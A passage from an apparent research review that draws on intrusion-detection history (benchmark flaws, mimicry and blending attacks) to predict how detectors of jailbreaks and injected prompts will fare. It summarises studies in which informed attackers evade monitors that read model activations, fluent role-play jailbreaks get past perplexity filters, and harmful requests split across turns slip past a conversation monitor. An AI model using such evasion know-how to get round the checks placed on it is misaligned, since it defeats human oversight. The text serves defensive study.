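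Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed that the evaluation data could make a poor detector look good. They used a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It examines one byte of the packet that opens a connection. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur, and afterwards it raises an alarm at any value not recorded, unless another anomaly occurred in the past minute. When the chosen byte was the third part of the sender's internet address, the detector caught 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which would have put it among the leading systems of 1999. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, the same detector caught no attacks.

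It had succeeded because only 29 outside addresses opened connections to the simulated site in the two attack-free weeks. The university server received connections from 24,924, and 45% of those appeared in only one session each. An unfamiliar address in the simulation was therefore almost always an attacker, even on a public web server, where unfamiliar visitors are normal. Some attacks could also be detected from the "time to live", a counter in each packet that drops by one at every router. Several unrelated attacks had values of 126 or 253, which never appeared in the training traffic, apparently because the organisers had generated attacks and normal traffic on different physical machines.

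Mahoney and Chan also retested four detectors of their own, all more serious designs. They judged whether each detection had a plausible cause. For example, an unfamiliar address counted as a plausible sign of password guessing on a private login service, but not of an attack on a public website. The table gives the results at 100 false alarms.

| Detector | Simulated traffic: attacks caught | With a plausible cause | Mixed traffic: attacks caught | With a plausible cause |
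|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Each detector lost more than half its detections. Most of the remaining detections were plausible, but there were fewer plausible ones than before, probably in part because the detectors reached their false-alarm limit sooner on real traffic. Mahoney and Chan admitted that their criteria were somewhat subjective, and their real traffic came from only one server. But the one-byte detector's collapse doesn't depend on those criteria and is hard to explain unless the simulation was at fault.

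Many researchers used KDD Cup 99 instead of the raw traffic. Other researchers had made this table from the 1998 data for a machine learning competition, with 41 measurements for each connection. Tavallaee and colleagues found that 78% of its training records and 75% of its test records were duplicates. Attacks made up about 80% of the training records but would be a tiny minority on a real network. Two kinds of flooding attack made up over 71% of the test set, and floods of that size are easy to spot by other means.

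To measure how hard the task was, Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven standard learning methods three times each, on different samples, without tuning them. All 21 classifiers correctly labelled the same 98% of records in the training set and the same 87% in the test set. A new method could therefore report an accuracy in the high nineties without improving on the standard ones. The duplicates could also make a method look worse than it was. One method scored only 65% because it misclassified a single record that occurred very often. Tavallaee and colleagues removed the duplicates and favoured the harder records in a new version, NSL-KDD, but they acknowledged that some of McHugh's objections still applied to it.

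### Problems beyond the old datasets

Better datasets alone did not solve the problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers, on subjects from malware to network intrusion, published over ten years at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every one. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly misrepresented the real problem, and 73% let a model learn from information it would not have had in practice, such as future data. More than half tested only in a laboratory, used unsuitable measures of performance, or neglected attackers who target the detector itself. The papers discussed only 22% of these problems.

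The audited papers were prominent ones rather than a random sample, and the reviewers counted a mistake even when it affected only part of the work. But all 49 researchers who replied to a survey about their audited papers accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the problems, and 92% said that laboratory-only testing was common in the field.

Arp and colleagues also showed how much such mistakes can matter. They compared Kitsune, a network anomaly detector, with a simple rule. Kitsune computes 115 measurements for each packet and feeds them to a set of autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal input and reproduce unusual input badly. The rule uses only the number of packets in a ten-second window. It flags any count that falls outside the middle half of the counts seen in clean traffic by more than one and a half times the width of that range. On a recording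 of the Mirai malware spreading through a small network, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

A count did so well because the infection in the recording was extremely noisy and all harmless activity seemed to stop when it began. Arp and colleagues did not suggest that the rule would catch Mirai on a real network. The comparison shows only that results on this recording cannot justify a complicated detector. Anyone who proposes an elaborate model of prompts or agent sessions can easily run the same check first, by testing how well length or the number of tool calls detects attacks.

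Such problems are still common. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) notes that CIC-IDS2017, which records simulated attacks on a test network, remains one of the most used benchmarks. Other researchers have documented systematic errors in its labels. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites an analysis that found six recurring flaws across seven popular benchmarks, including mislabelled traffic and too little variety.

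Campos tested how much of the high scores on CIC-IDS2017 came from the way researchers divide the data. Researchers usually shuffle all the records and set some aside for testing. But one attack can produce thousands of nearly identical records, so a shuffled test set mostly contains near-copies of training records. Campos instead held out whole attack campaigns, using the day of the attack as an approximation where the data did not identify the campaign. The table shows the best results for telling attacks from harmless traffic. F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate, and is high only when both are high.

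| Data and test | True-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, shuffled | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.997 |
| Original data, whole campaigns held out | 47.4% | 80.1% | 0.596 |
| Corrected data, whole campaigns held out | 91.2% | 98.9% | 0.949 |

The classifier missed more than half the attacks when the campaigns were held out. Correcting the data recovered most of the loss, so errors in the records had partly caused it. Campos kept only successful attacks from the corrected version, which may have made the task easier. About a quarter of the records in that version belong to attacks. If only one in a thousand did, the same error rates would mean that only about 20% of alerts were real attacks.

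Classifiers also did worse on networks they had not been trained on. The best classifier that Campos trained on the 2017 data caught 68% of attacks in a 2018 dataset from a similar test network, with largely the same attack tools. Among those trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, the classifier with the best overall score caught only 40% of attacks, and nearly half of its alerts were false. Some models recognised cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page, even though the data recorded only the size and timing of traffic, not its text. Campos suspects that they had learned a quirk of how the test network produced the attack. Detectors that use shape features such as these can therefore appear to succeed because of how researchers made the data. A test for jailbreaks or hijacked agents runs the same risk if it takes its attacks from one source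 and its harmless examples from another.

### Where learned detection worked

Spam filtering is probably the most familiar success. A simple filter counts how often each word appears in wanted and unwanted mail, then combines the evidence from the words in a new message. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that such a filter has many examples of both, so it does not have to recognise spam only by its difference from normal mail. Users supply new examples whenever they mark a message as junk, so the filter can adapt as spam changes. A missed spam message is a small annoyance, and a legitimate message flagged by mistake usually sits in a folder where the user can find it.

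Commercial products did use anomaly detection in the strict sense for heavily aggregated traffic, such as the total volume entering a network each hour. Aggregation helps because one user's traffic is too erratic to predict, while the total for many users is steadier. Suppose each of 10,000 users sends one gigabyte an hour on average, with a standard deviation of five. If the users act independently, their total has a mean of 10,000 gigabytes and a standard deviation of only 500, because the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of users. A flood that doubles the total is then twenty standard deviations above the mean. Real totals vary more than this because people work at the same hours and traffic comes in bursts, but a model can allow for the time of day and the day of the week.

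The same aggregation hides small attacks. A thief who copies 50 gigabytes from one computer adds only a tenth of a standard deviation to the total, which nobody would notice. Volume profiles can detect floods because a flood does its harm through volume, which the detector measures directly. Most other attacks change traffic volume only as a side effect, if at all.

Card fraud detection lies between the two. A bank knows the amount, time, place and type of merchant for each purchase, and can compare them with the cardholder's past purchases. It also learns from confirmed frauds, because customers dispute charges they did not make. When a purchase looks odd, the bank can ask the customer whether they made it, then approve or block the charge. This makes false alarms easy to resolve and largely closes the semantic gap.

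In all three cases the detector has a narrow task, and somebody can easily act on an alert. Spam filters and fraud detectors also receive a steady supply of confirmed examples. Volume profiles don't, but the volume they track is stable enough to predict. Only volume profiles rely purely on form, because spam filters use the words of the message and fraud detectors can use the merchant's type or location, which gives some indication of what a purchase was for.

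Sommer and Paxson similarly advised researchers to start by defining a specific threat, including the environment the detector will protect, the harm a missed attack would do, and how skilled and determined the attackers are. The detector should then look for a particular kind of attack, and its designer should be able to explain why the chosen measurements would reveal it. To reduce false alarms, designers can aggregate measurements over longer periods or use other information to filter alerts.

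For evaluation, they recommended real traffic from more than one network. If the owners cannot release the data, researchers can send them the analysis program and receive only the results. They also recommended examining individual false alarms and misses by hand, and checking why the detector caught the attacks it did. Mahoney and Chan's study shows the value of that last check, because the detectors were recognising the simulation and the total number of detections did not reveal this.

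### Predictions for AI systems

If attacks on AI systems resemble network intrusions in the relevant ways, this history supports six predictions.

1. False alarms will limit detectors before missed attacks do. A detector may catch most attacks in a test but flag too many ordinary prompts or sessions for anyone to use it at that threshold. This prediction would be wrong if detectors could catch most attacks on live traffic while flagging no more than about one harmless item in 10,000.

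2. Detectors will catch variants of known attacks better than new kinds. A reworded version of a familiar jailbreak should be easier to detect than a technique with no counterpart in the training data. Campos's results suggest that even variants can be difficult, since some of the held-out campaigns used new tools for familiar kinds of attack.

3. Attackers who know what a detector measures will make those measurements look normal. In the simulated DARPA traffic, the only mail connections without the customary opening greeting were two attacks. Mahoney and Chan noted that an attacker could simply add the greeting, which had nothing to do with how the attacks worked. Prompt length and the order of tool calls should be just as easy to adjust whenever an attack does not depend on them.

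4. Detectors will become less accurate with age. New devices, programs and attacks change what a network monitor records, as Goldschmidt and Chudá describe. AI systems may change more abruptly, because a new version of a model can alter how people write prompts and how agents use their tools within a day.

5. Anomaly detection will work best in narrow settings. An agent that only processes invoices has a limited set of normal actions, much like the mail program that Forrest and colleagues monitored. A general chatbot does not. Campos found some support for specialisation even among trained classifiers: on the 2018 data, a model that looked for only one kind of flooding attack caught 68% of it, compared with 0.2% for a model that had to name every kind. But about half of the specialised model's alerts were false.

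6. Benchmarks will make detectors look better than they are in use. Scores should fall when researchers hold out whole families of attacks, take attacks and harmless examples from the same source, or move a detector to another system. A simple baseline should sometimes match an elaborate detector.

Three differences between networks and AI systems could upset these predictions. The most important is that a defender can now use a language model to interpret a prompt or an action. A network monitor could detect an unfamiliar address but not the visitor's intent. A language model may recognise a request for help with a poisoning even if the wording is new, because it was trained on other text about poisons. This would weaken the second prediction, because a new attack could still have familiar content. The model could also explain its alert, which would narrow the semantic gap. The third prediction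 would be weaker too, since an attacker can easily change a prompt's length but cannot always hide the request and still get a useful answer. However, the model has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to mislead it as well.

A company that runs its own model can monitor the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. The nearest precedent in intrusion detection is system-call monitoring, which records what a program does rather than what arrives over the network. Internal activity may show that the model is treating a passage as an instruction, even when the passage looks ordinary. An outside attacker cannot observe this activity directly, and so would find it harder to imitate normal activity. This advantage shrinks if the attacker can download the same model and test attacks on it.

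The third difference is how much of a person's time alerts take. Axelsson assumed one security officer with limited time, whereas an AI provider can have another model examine thousands of alerts before a person sees any. This would loosen the limit in the first prediction if the two models make different mistakes. The gain would be smaller if the system blocks a prompt or stops an agent before the second model has checked the alert, because a false alarm would then interrupt the user even if no analyst reads it.

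## Experiments in which attackers imitate normal activity

Researchers have tested the prediction about imitation by trying to evade working detectors. In most of these experiments, an attack that a detector had previously caught evaded it after the researchers changed the attack to look normal. The effort required varied widely, depending mainly on whether the detector measured something the attack could do without.

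### The same goal by an accepted route

Forrest and colleagues had foreseen mimicry attacks on their detector. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) worked out how to tell whether such an attack exists, and then looked for one. They assumed the intruder knows how the detector works and can predict most of its database, because the same version of a program behaves much the same on every machine. They also assumed the intruder can take control of the program without causing any unusual system calls.

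In the earlier example with six stored sequences, suppose an intruder takes over just after the program has called open, and needs it to call read and then open again. Doing this directly produces the sequence open, read, open, which is not in the database. The intruder can avoid the mismatch by adding two mmap calls, if they don't interfere with the attack. The sequence is then open, read, mmap, mmap, open, and every window of three calls in it is in the database. An intruder who needs to call write can't avoid a mismatch this way, because no stored sequence contains that call.

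Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call could serve as harmless filler, because the detectors they knew of recorded which calls a program made but not whether they succeeded. The intruder also doesn't have to follow a path that the real program could take, because the detector's database holds only short sequences of calls, which can be combined in many ways that never occurred in training.

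Their formal version uses two sets. *A* is the set of all call sequences that raise no alarm, and *M* is the set of all call sequences that achieve the intruder's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅

With a window of six calls, whether a call raises an alarm depends only on that call and the five before it. A finite-state machine, which changes state with each call, can therefore represent the detector. Another can represent the intruder's goal as a list of required calls with any amount of filler between them. Standard algorithms can check whether the two machines accept a common sequence, and produce one if they do. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the search took less than a second. A defender can run the same search before installing a detector.

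Wagner and Soto tested their search for disguised attacks on pH, a descendant of Forrest's detector that also slows a program down when its behaviour looks abnormal. They trained pH on an FTP server by running hundreds of large downloads over two days, and confirmed that it caught a published attack on that server. Their first search for a disguised version failed. The published attack opened a command shell for the intruder, and three of the system calls it used could not appear in any sequence that pH accepted. Wagner and Soto then changed the attack's goal to adding an administrator's account to the password file, which they thought might suit an intruder just as well. This time the search found an accepted sequence of more than 130 calls, eight of which carried out the attack.

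The sequence caused no mismatches, so a lower alarm threshold would not have helped. Stide, which accepts fewer sequences than pH, accepted it too. But Wagner and Soto never turned the sequence into a working attack or ran it against a protected machine, and they studied only one attack on one program. They concluded that the risk was real but that they could not say how large it was.

An attacker can sometimes do harm without changing the system calls a program makes. Wagner and Soto imagined a compromised mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive. The program would make the same calls in the same order as before, so no model of the calls could detect the change.

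### Checking arguments and the opening stage

One answer to Wagner and Soto was to record more about each system call. Kruegel and colleagues proposed in 2003 that a detector should check the call's arguments, such as the name of the file a program opens. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues extended this idea in *Anomalous System Call Detection*. Their detector builds a separate profile for each kind of call a program makes and uses several models to check different properties of each argument.

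The simplest model uses the length of a string. It learns the mean and variance of past lengths, and gives any longer string a score of

variance / (length − mean)²

The string-length score uses the Chebyshev bound, as Denning's test did. If file names average 20 characters with a variance of 100, a name of 220 characters scores 100/200², or 0.25%, which is highly suspicious. Strings of average length or less get the least suspicious score. Padding therefore works against an attacker, since a string looks more suspicious the further it exceeds the average length.

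*What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) reports that checking system-call arguments exposed Wagner and Soto's disguised attack. The filler calls that disguised it had no real purpose, so their arguments were often very odd.

Attackers could still imitate normal activity. Mutz and colleagues acknowledged that their detector works only if an attack shows up in the arguments and uses values that differ substantially from normal ones. Wagner and Soto had already pointed out that an intruder could wait for a program to open some file and substitute a different file name. For example, "/lib/libc.so", a common program library, has twelve characters and "/etc/shadow", a file that stores passwords, has eleven, so a model of length cannot distinguish them. To detect the substitution, the detector needs information about which files the program normally opens, or that the password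 file is sensitive.

Other designs recorded which part of a program had issued each system call. Inoue and Somayaji report that these designs forced intruders to use more complicated attacks, but that Kruegel's group showed such attacks were possible.

Other researchers questioned the assumption that an intruder can take control of a program without causing unusual behavior. Until the intruder has control, the program runs its own code, often on malformed input, and may behave oddly in ways the intruder cannot prevent. The researchers recorded complete attacks on four Unix programs, including the opening stage that Wagner and Soto had left out, and then used an automated search to disguise the later stage. The table gives the share of windows that stide flagged as unfamiliar. The last column gives the calculated share that would remain if the later stage of the original attack raised no alarms.

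| Program attacked | Original attack | Disguised attack | Original opening with a perfectly disguised later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceroute (network diagnosis) | 60.7% | 20.6% | 4.7% |
| Restore (backup) | 84.7% | 46.1% | 25.0% |
| Samba (file sharing) | 10.0% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| FTP server | 22.7% | 19.1% | 16.5% |

The disguise helped least against the FTP server, where the opening stage accounted for 86% of the system calls and 73% of the mismatches. An intruder can lower the percentage by making the later stage longer, as happened with Samba. That doesn't help against pH, which counts the anomalies among the last 128 calls and doubles its delay with each one. At the settings in these tests, 30 anomalies would delay a single call by about 124 days. pH delayed both the original and the disguised attacks by days, so it could have stopped them before the later stage did any damage.

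These figures may overstate how well the detectors work. The researchers trained them on only five to ten kinds of normal use for each program, so legitimate use outside that range might also have looked anomalous. Some attacks also have no opening stage that looks anomalous. An intruder with a stolen password, for example, doesn't have to break into a program. But an attacker who does have to change the opening stage must usually find another way to exploit the weakness, or another weakness, which takes much more work than adding filler calls.

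### What resistance to mimicry cost the defender

Inoue and Somayaji thought efforts to counter mimicry had made detectors worse. A detector that records more about each call has more combinations to learn, so it needs more training and is more likely to raise an alarm over legitimate behaviour it has not seen. Some designers avoided this by deriving the model from the program's code instead of observing the program in use. Such a model accepts everything the program was written to do, which almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses attacks that misuse existing code. For example, an intruder can plant a link that a mail program follows, causing it to overwrite a file of the intruder's choice.

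They also doubted that mimicry mattered much in practice. They considered only one of the attacks in Forrest's 1996 experiments a realistic candidate for mimicry, because the others did not inject code that an intruder could rearrange. They thought organisations had rejected anomaly detection because of its training requirements and the false alarms they expected, not because attackers could evade it. Attackers can also evade virus scanners and firewalls, and organisations still use them.

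Somayaji had designed pH, so he had a stake in the argument, and the two acknowledged that published false-positive rates were hard to compare. But their explanation agrees with what Sommer and Paxson later found on working networks. The shortage of mimicry in practice is also weak evidence of how attackers would respond to a widely used detector. Wagner and Soto expected attackers to start imitating normal activity only once such detectors were widely used, and the detectors never were.

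### Blending into network traffic

Attackers and defenders had a similar contest over network traffic. Signature detectors had trouble with polymorphic attacks, which change their bytes with every copy so that no fixed pattern matches. But the copies also differed from ordinary traffic, and an anomaly detector could look for that difference. PAYL, a detector by Ke Wang and Salvatore Stolfo, recorded how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred in normal packets of a given length, and flagged packets with unusual frequencies.

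*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) showed how an attacker could give an attack packet the same byte frequencies as normal traffic. The attacker replaces the attack's bytes with bytes that are common in normal traffic, then adds padding until the frequencies match. The packet must also carry instructions for reversing the replacement, which take up some of its space.

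Fogla and colleagues used fifteen days of web traffic to their university department. They trained PAYL on the first fourteen days, over four million packets, and built the attacker's imitation of PAYL's model from the last day. For the version of PAYL that counted single bytes, the imitation stabilized after only 8 to 14 packets of a given length. PAYL caught every copy of the attack made with an older tool that only added padding, but the blending attacks evaded it. The table shows the minimum number of packets across which the attacker had to spread the attack to avoid detection at different PAYL thresholds.

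| PAYL's false-positive rate | Packets of 418 bytes | Packets of 730 bytes | Packets of 1,460 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 1% | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2 | 1 |

An attack of five medium-sized packets evaded detection even when the defender flagged one normal packet in ten. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, still ten times looser than Axelsson's requirement, one large packet was enough. Because attacks are rare, the defender has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and a higher threshold lets cruder imitations through. A version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes did hardly any better, because it also needed higher thresholds to keep false alarms down.

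Fogla and Lee (2006) proved in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* that finding the best possible disguise for an attack is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives the defender only limited protection, because an attacker just needs a disguise that scores below the threshold, and Fogla and Lee showed that existing solvers for such problems can find near-optimal disguises. Attackers later used blending in real exploits.

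### Keeping part of the detector secret

PAYL's designers responded with a new detector, *Anagram* (Wang, Parekh and Stolfo). It stores every distinct short sequence of bytes that occurs in normal traffic, much as stide stores sequences of system calls, whereas PAYL counted single bytes. A packet's score is the share of its sequences that Anagram has not stored. In one test with five-byte sequences, Anagram caught all the worms and viruses while flagging about 0.006% of normal packets.

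Wang and colleagues then adapted the blending attack to Anagram by padding the packets with ordinary web addresses from the target site. Anagram still caught every version. At least 15% to 20% of the sequences in each packet belonged to the code that unpacks and runs the attack, and padding could not disguise that code as a web address. In the worst case, Anagram had a false-positive rate of about 0.1% when set to catch every packet.

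A more patient attacker could use still more padding, so each copy of Anagram divides packets into two parts according to a secret random pattern, scores the parts separately and uses the higher score. Suppose 20 of a packet's 1,000 sequences are unfamiliar, which gives it a score of 2%. If all 20 fall into a part with 400 sequences, that part scores 5%. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern cannot place the padding to dilute both parts.

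Dividing the packet gives limited protection, because it can raise an attack's score only about threefold. Wang and colleagues kept one part from being more than twice the size of the other, since very uneven parts caused too many false alarms, so the smaller part holds at least a third of the packet. They considered an extreme case in which the attacker puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. To catch that, Anagram would need a threshold so low that it would flag 10% to 25% of all packets.

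They thought Anagram could still be useful. Flagged packets could go to a slower copy of the server, with extra monitoring to detect an attack as it runs. If a tenth of the traffic takes 20% longer, the average response time rises by only 2%. Like the second check on flagged prompts discussed earlier, this makes a poor alarm useful as a filter. As a standalone alarm, Anagram makes imitation harder but does not prevent it. The attacker has to send many more packets and does not know in advance which of them will stand out. The secret is also lost if an intruder gets into the machine that holds it.

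### Graphs of processes and files

Many recent detectors for individual computers use a provenance graph, a record of which processes started which others and which files each one read or wrote. If a mail program saves an attachment, and the attachment starts a shell that reads the password file, the graph links these events even when hours pass between them. A list of system calls from one program would show only part of the chain.

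In 2023, *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, by Goyal, Han and colleagues, found that mimicry attacks still worked despite the extra context, because of systematic choices in the design of these detectors. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban describe two ways to evade the earlier graph detectors. Attackers can hide malicious activity among common harmless events, or replace rare events with common sequences that do the same thing. These methods resemble the filler and substitution of 2002. They work less well on newer detectors, which also consider what events mean, when they happen and what surrounds each process or file in the graph. An attacker who matches only the frequency of events leaves those other features unchanged.

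Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) judged in *MirGuard* that the newer graph-based detectors were still vulnerable to attackers who manipulate the structure of the graph, and that no earlier defence had fully solved this problem.

### Informed attacks on jailbreak detectors

Some jailbreak detectors monitor the model's internal activity instead of the text of the prompt. In the following experiments, the attacker has full access to both the model and the detector, which is a worst case for a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

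*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detectors of this kind against attackers who knew how each one worked. The detection rate of one, HiddenDetect, fell almost to zero, and 78% of attempts on one model and 90% on another produced a harmful answer without being detected. The paper's own detector, which tracks how a prompt's internal representation changes from layer to layer, still caught 85% of attacks on one of the models when the attackers knew how it worked.

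*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examined a detector whose designers had reported that no attacks succeeded in some settings. An informed attack succeeded 46% of the time on average and 53% in the strongest of the main tests. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples left the success rate between 44% and 64%, so the weakness did not come from an unlucky choice of threshold.

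They then built their own detector, RTV, which measures the model's refusal signal, a pattern of internal activity that accompanies the decision to decline a request. RTV measures this signal at three layers of the network and five positions in the prompt, which gives fifteen numbers. It learns what these numbers look like for harmless prompts and for openly harmful ones that the model would normally refuse, then flags any prompt that is far from both groups, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

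| Attacker's knowledge | Detector attacked | Successful attacks | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows JBShield | JBShield | 53.4% | 1 |
| Knows JBShield | RTV | 0% | 1 |
| Knows RTV (strongest attack tried) | RTV | 7% | 13 |

Derya and Sunar attribute the last result to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. This kind of jailbreak works by disturbing the refusal signal, while RTV accepts a prompt only if the signal looks normal. Making the signal look normal again tends to undo the jailbreak. The informed attackers still overcame the model's refusal on about 95% of prompts, but they rarely evaded RTV at the same time. The few successful attempts took about 180 steps on average, while most others used nearly all of the 600 allowed. This suggests that some requests are easy to disguise and that more computing alone would not produce many more successes.

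The result is promising, but it comes from one model and from attacks that RTV's own designers devised. JBShield also looked secure until somebody else attacked it. Derya and Sunar did not test attackers who can manipulate the model's internal representations directly, and they note that earlier researchers had defeated other detectors that way.

False alarms are a problem too. The table uses a threshold that flags about 5% of legitimate prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 0.2% of RTV's alerts would point to actual attacks, even if it caught every one. RTV caught all of the attacks aimed at JBShield at a false-positive rate of 5%, but 81% of them at a rate of 1%.

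### When imitation is expensive

Wagner and Soto's two sets can explain the different results. An attacker can easily hide if some ways to reach the goal look normal to the detector, but can't hide without giving up the goal if every way disturbs the feature that the detector measures. Imitation shrinks the total variation distance between attacks and harmless activity, so a feature is useful against an informed attacker only to the extent that imitation can't remove that distance.

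Attackers face few restrictions on the order of system calls and the frequency of bytes, because they can add filler or change the encoding without changing what the attack does. The code that unpacks an attack is harder to remove, which is why Anagram did better than PAYL. Floods and port scans are even harder to disguise, because a flood requires a high volume of traffic and an attacker could avoid failed connections during a scan only by already having the information the scan is meant to find.

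Detectors that measure form can therefore withstand imitation when the attack needs that form to do harm. Some automated jailbreaks need the gibberish that perplexity filters detect, but an attacker can switch to a jailbreak written in fluent prose.

Switching to another method of attack also weakens detection based on features that seem closely connected to the attack, because a feature that one method cannot avoid may be absent from another that gets the same result. Wagner and Soto could not hide a command shell, so they used an attack that did not need one. Similarly, RTV caught only 58% of jailbreaks from one established method, which uses another language model to write natural-sounding prompts. Nobody had designed these prompts to evade RTV, but the internal signals they produced were already close to those of harmless prompts.

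How much the extra computation hinders an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. Using thirteen times as much computation is a small obstacle if a program does the work and one success is enough. The low success rate is a bigger obstacle, because the successes were concentrated on requests that were easy to disguise. An attacker who would accept any of a hundred harmful answers can try them all and keep the few that get through, but one who needs a particular answer may never get it, however many times they retry.

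## Controlled tests on prompts and injected text

Most controlled tests of detectors for AI systems use published attacks that were not designed to evade the detector being tested. An attacker who adapts to a detector could still use these attacks if nothing else worked better, so the detection rates in this section are upper limits on what the detectors would achieve against such an attacker.

### Measuring how surprising a prompt is

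Researchers usually calculate perplexity, defined earlier, with logarithms. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *P*(token *t* | earlier tokens) )

*P* is the language model's probability for each token. The following probabilities for a five-token prompt are invented.

| Token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| cat | 1/4 | 1.39 |
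| sat | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| on | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Tuesday | 1/16 | 2.77 |

The last column adds up to 6.93 and averages 1.386, and exp(1.386) is 4. On average, the prompt is as surprising as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. "Tuesday" is much less likely than the other words, but the average doesn't show this.

This averaging helps an attacker who appends a short piece of gibberish to a long prompt. If an ordinary prompt of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 4, and the attacker adds ten tokens that each have a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises only to about 6.6. Windowed perplexity instead divides the prompt into short windows and uses the highest score. With windows of ten tokens, a window that holds only the gibberish has a perplexity of 1,024. If the gibberish falls half in one window and half in the next, each scores only 64. Windowed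 perplexity can therefore detect a short burst of unlikely text, but the score depends on the length and position of the windows, and the method can miss a long passage in which every token is only slightly unlikely.

A running sum can detect that kind of passage. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, apply one to entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before reading it. If the model considers four tokens equally likely and rules out all others, the entropy is 2 bits, whichever of the four comes next. Their detector first measures entropy throughout the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. It then expresses the entropy at each of the user's tokens as a distance *z* above or below the median for the system prompt, in units of the usual spread.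 The running sum *W* starts at zero and changes with each token:

*W*(*t*) = max(0, *W*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*))

The detector raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold, which is 4 in this invented example. Statisticians call this method CUSUM and have used it since the 1950s to detect small, lasting changes.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
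| *W* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

No single token stands out, but the sum passes the threshold at the eighth token. The sum was last zero at the fourth, so the detector estimates that the suspicious passage began at the fifth. The detector cannot determine why the model became less certain. A harmless prompt that switches to a language the model predicts less well could produce the same rise. Like perplexity, the sum does not show whether a request is harmful.

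### Perplexity filters and fluent jailbreaks

Researchers designed perplexity filters for jailbreaks in 2023 to counter attacks such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in which a program searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. The string is usually gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* cites two of the filter's inventors, Alon and Kamfonas, who found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Some harmless prompts also scored that high, so Alon and Kamfonas added a classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length.

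*Breaking the Assumptions* then tested a perplexity filter on 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts were written in ordinary language and used devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Testing each prompt with six open models and five thresholds produced 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

The 3,000 records reuse the same 100 prompts, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The result also follows partly from the study's definition of fluent jailbreaks as prompts with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text. The study still shows that such prompts exist in public collections and work on some models. With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while the other two complied with 24 and 56.

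Two other defences in the audit failed for a related reason. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on the responses. This can ruin an optimised suffix, but a role-play scenario keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors. On one model, successful jailbreaks rose from 24 to 38 out of 100 with SmoothLLM in use. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of the prompt and checks what remains, to try to expose a plain harmful request. Attacks succeeded 13.16% of the time whether it erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, because the harmful request was spread through the whole text.

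The audit also tested a monitor that scored each turn of a conversation for harmfulness and kept a running sum. Attackers split a harmful request across four innocent-looking turns. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the conversations with a jailbreak and 15.1% of those without one. Adding up the scores could not help because the attacks scored no higher on average than harmless conversations. Half of the scores came from a keyword list and half from a language model. The audit pooled the two, so its figures do not show whether the language model did better than the keyword list.

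### Harmless prompts with the same perplexity as attacks

Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed a test in which overall perplexity could not distinguish attacks from harmless prompts. They collected 1,012 harmful requests with machine-optimised suffixes from five attack methods, several of which are designed to make the suffix fluent. They then chose 1,012 harmless prompts from a multilingual set of questions and a set of instructions, matching their perplexities to those of the fluent attacks. As intended, overall perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 across six open models.

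The order of the tokens still contained information. The best windowed perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.91, depending on the model, and the running sum had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. The best window length ranged from one to fifteen tokens, and a defender would not know it in advance. On one model, Vicuna-7B, windowed perplexity ranked prompts better than the running sum did.

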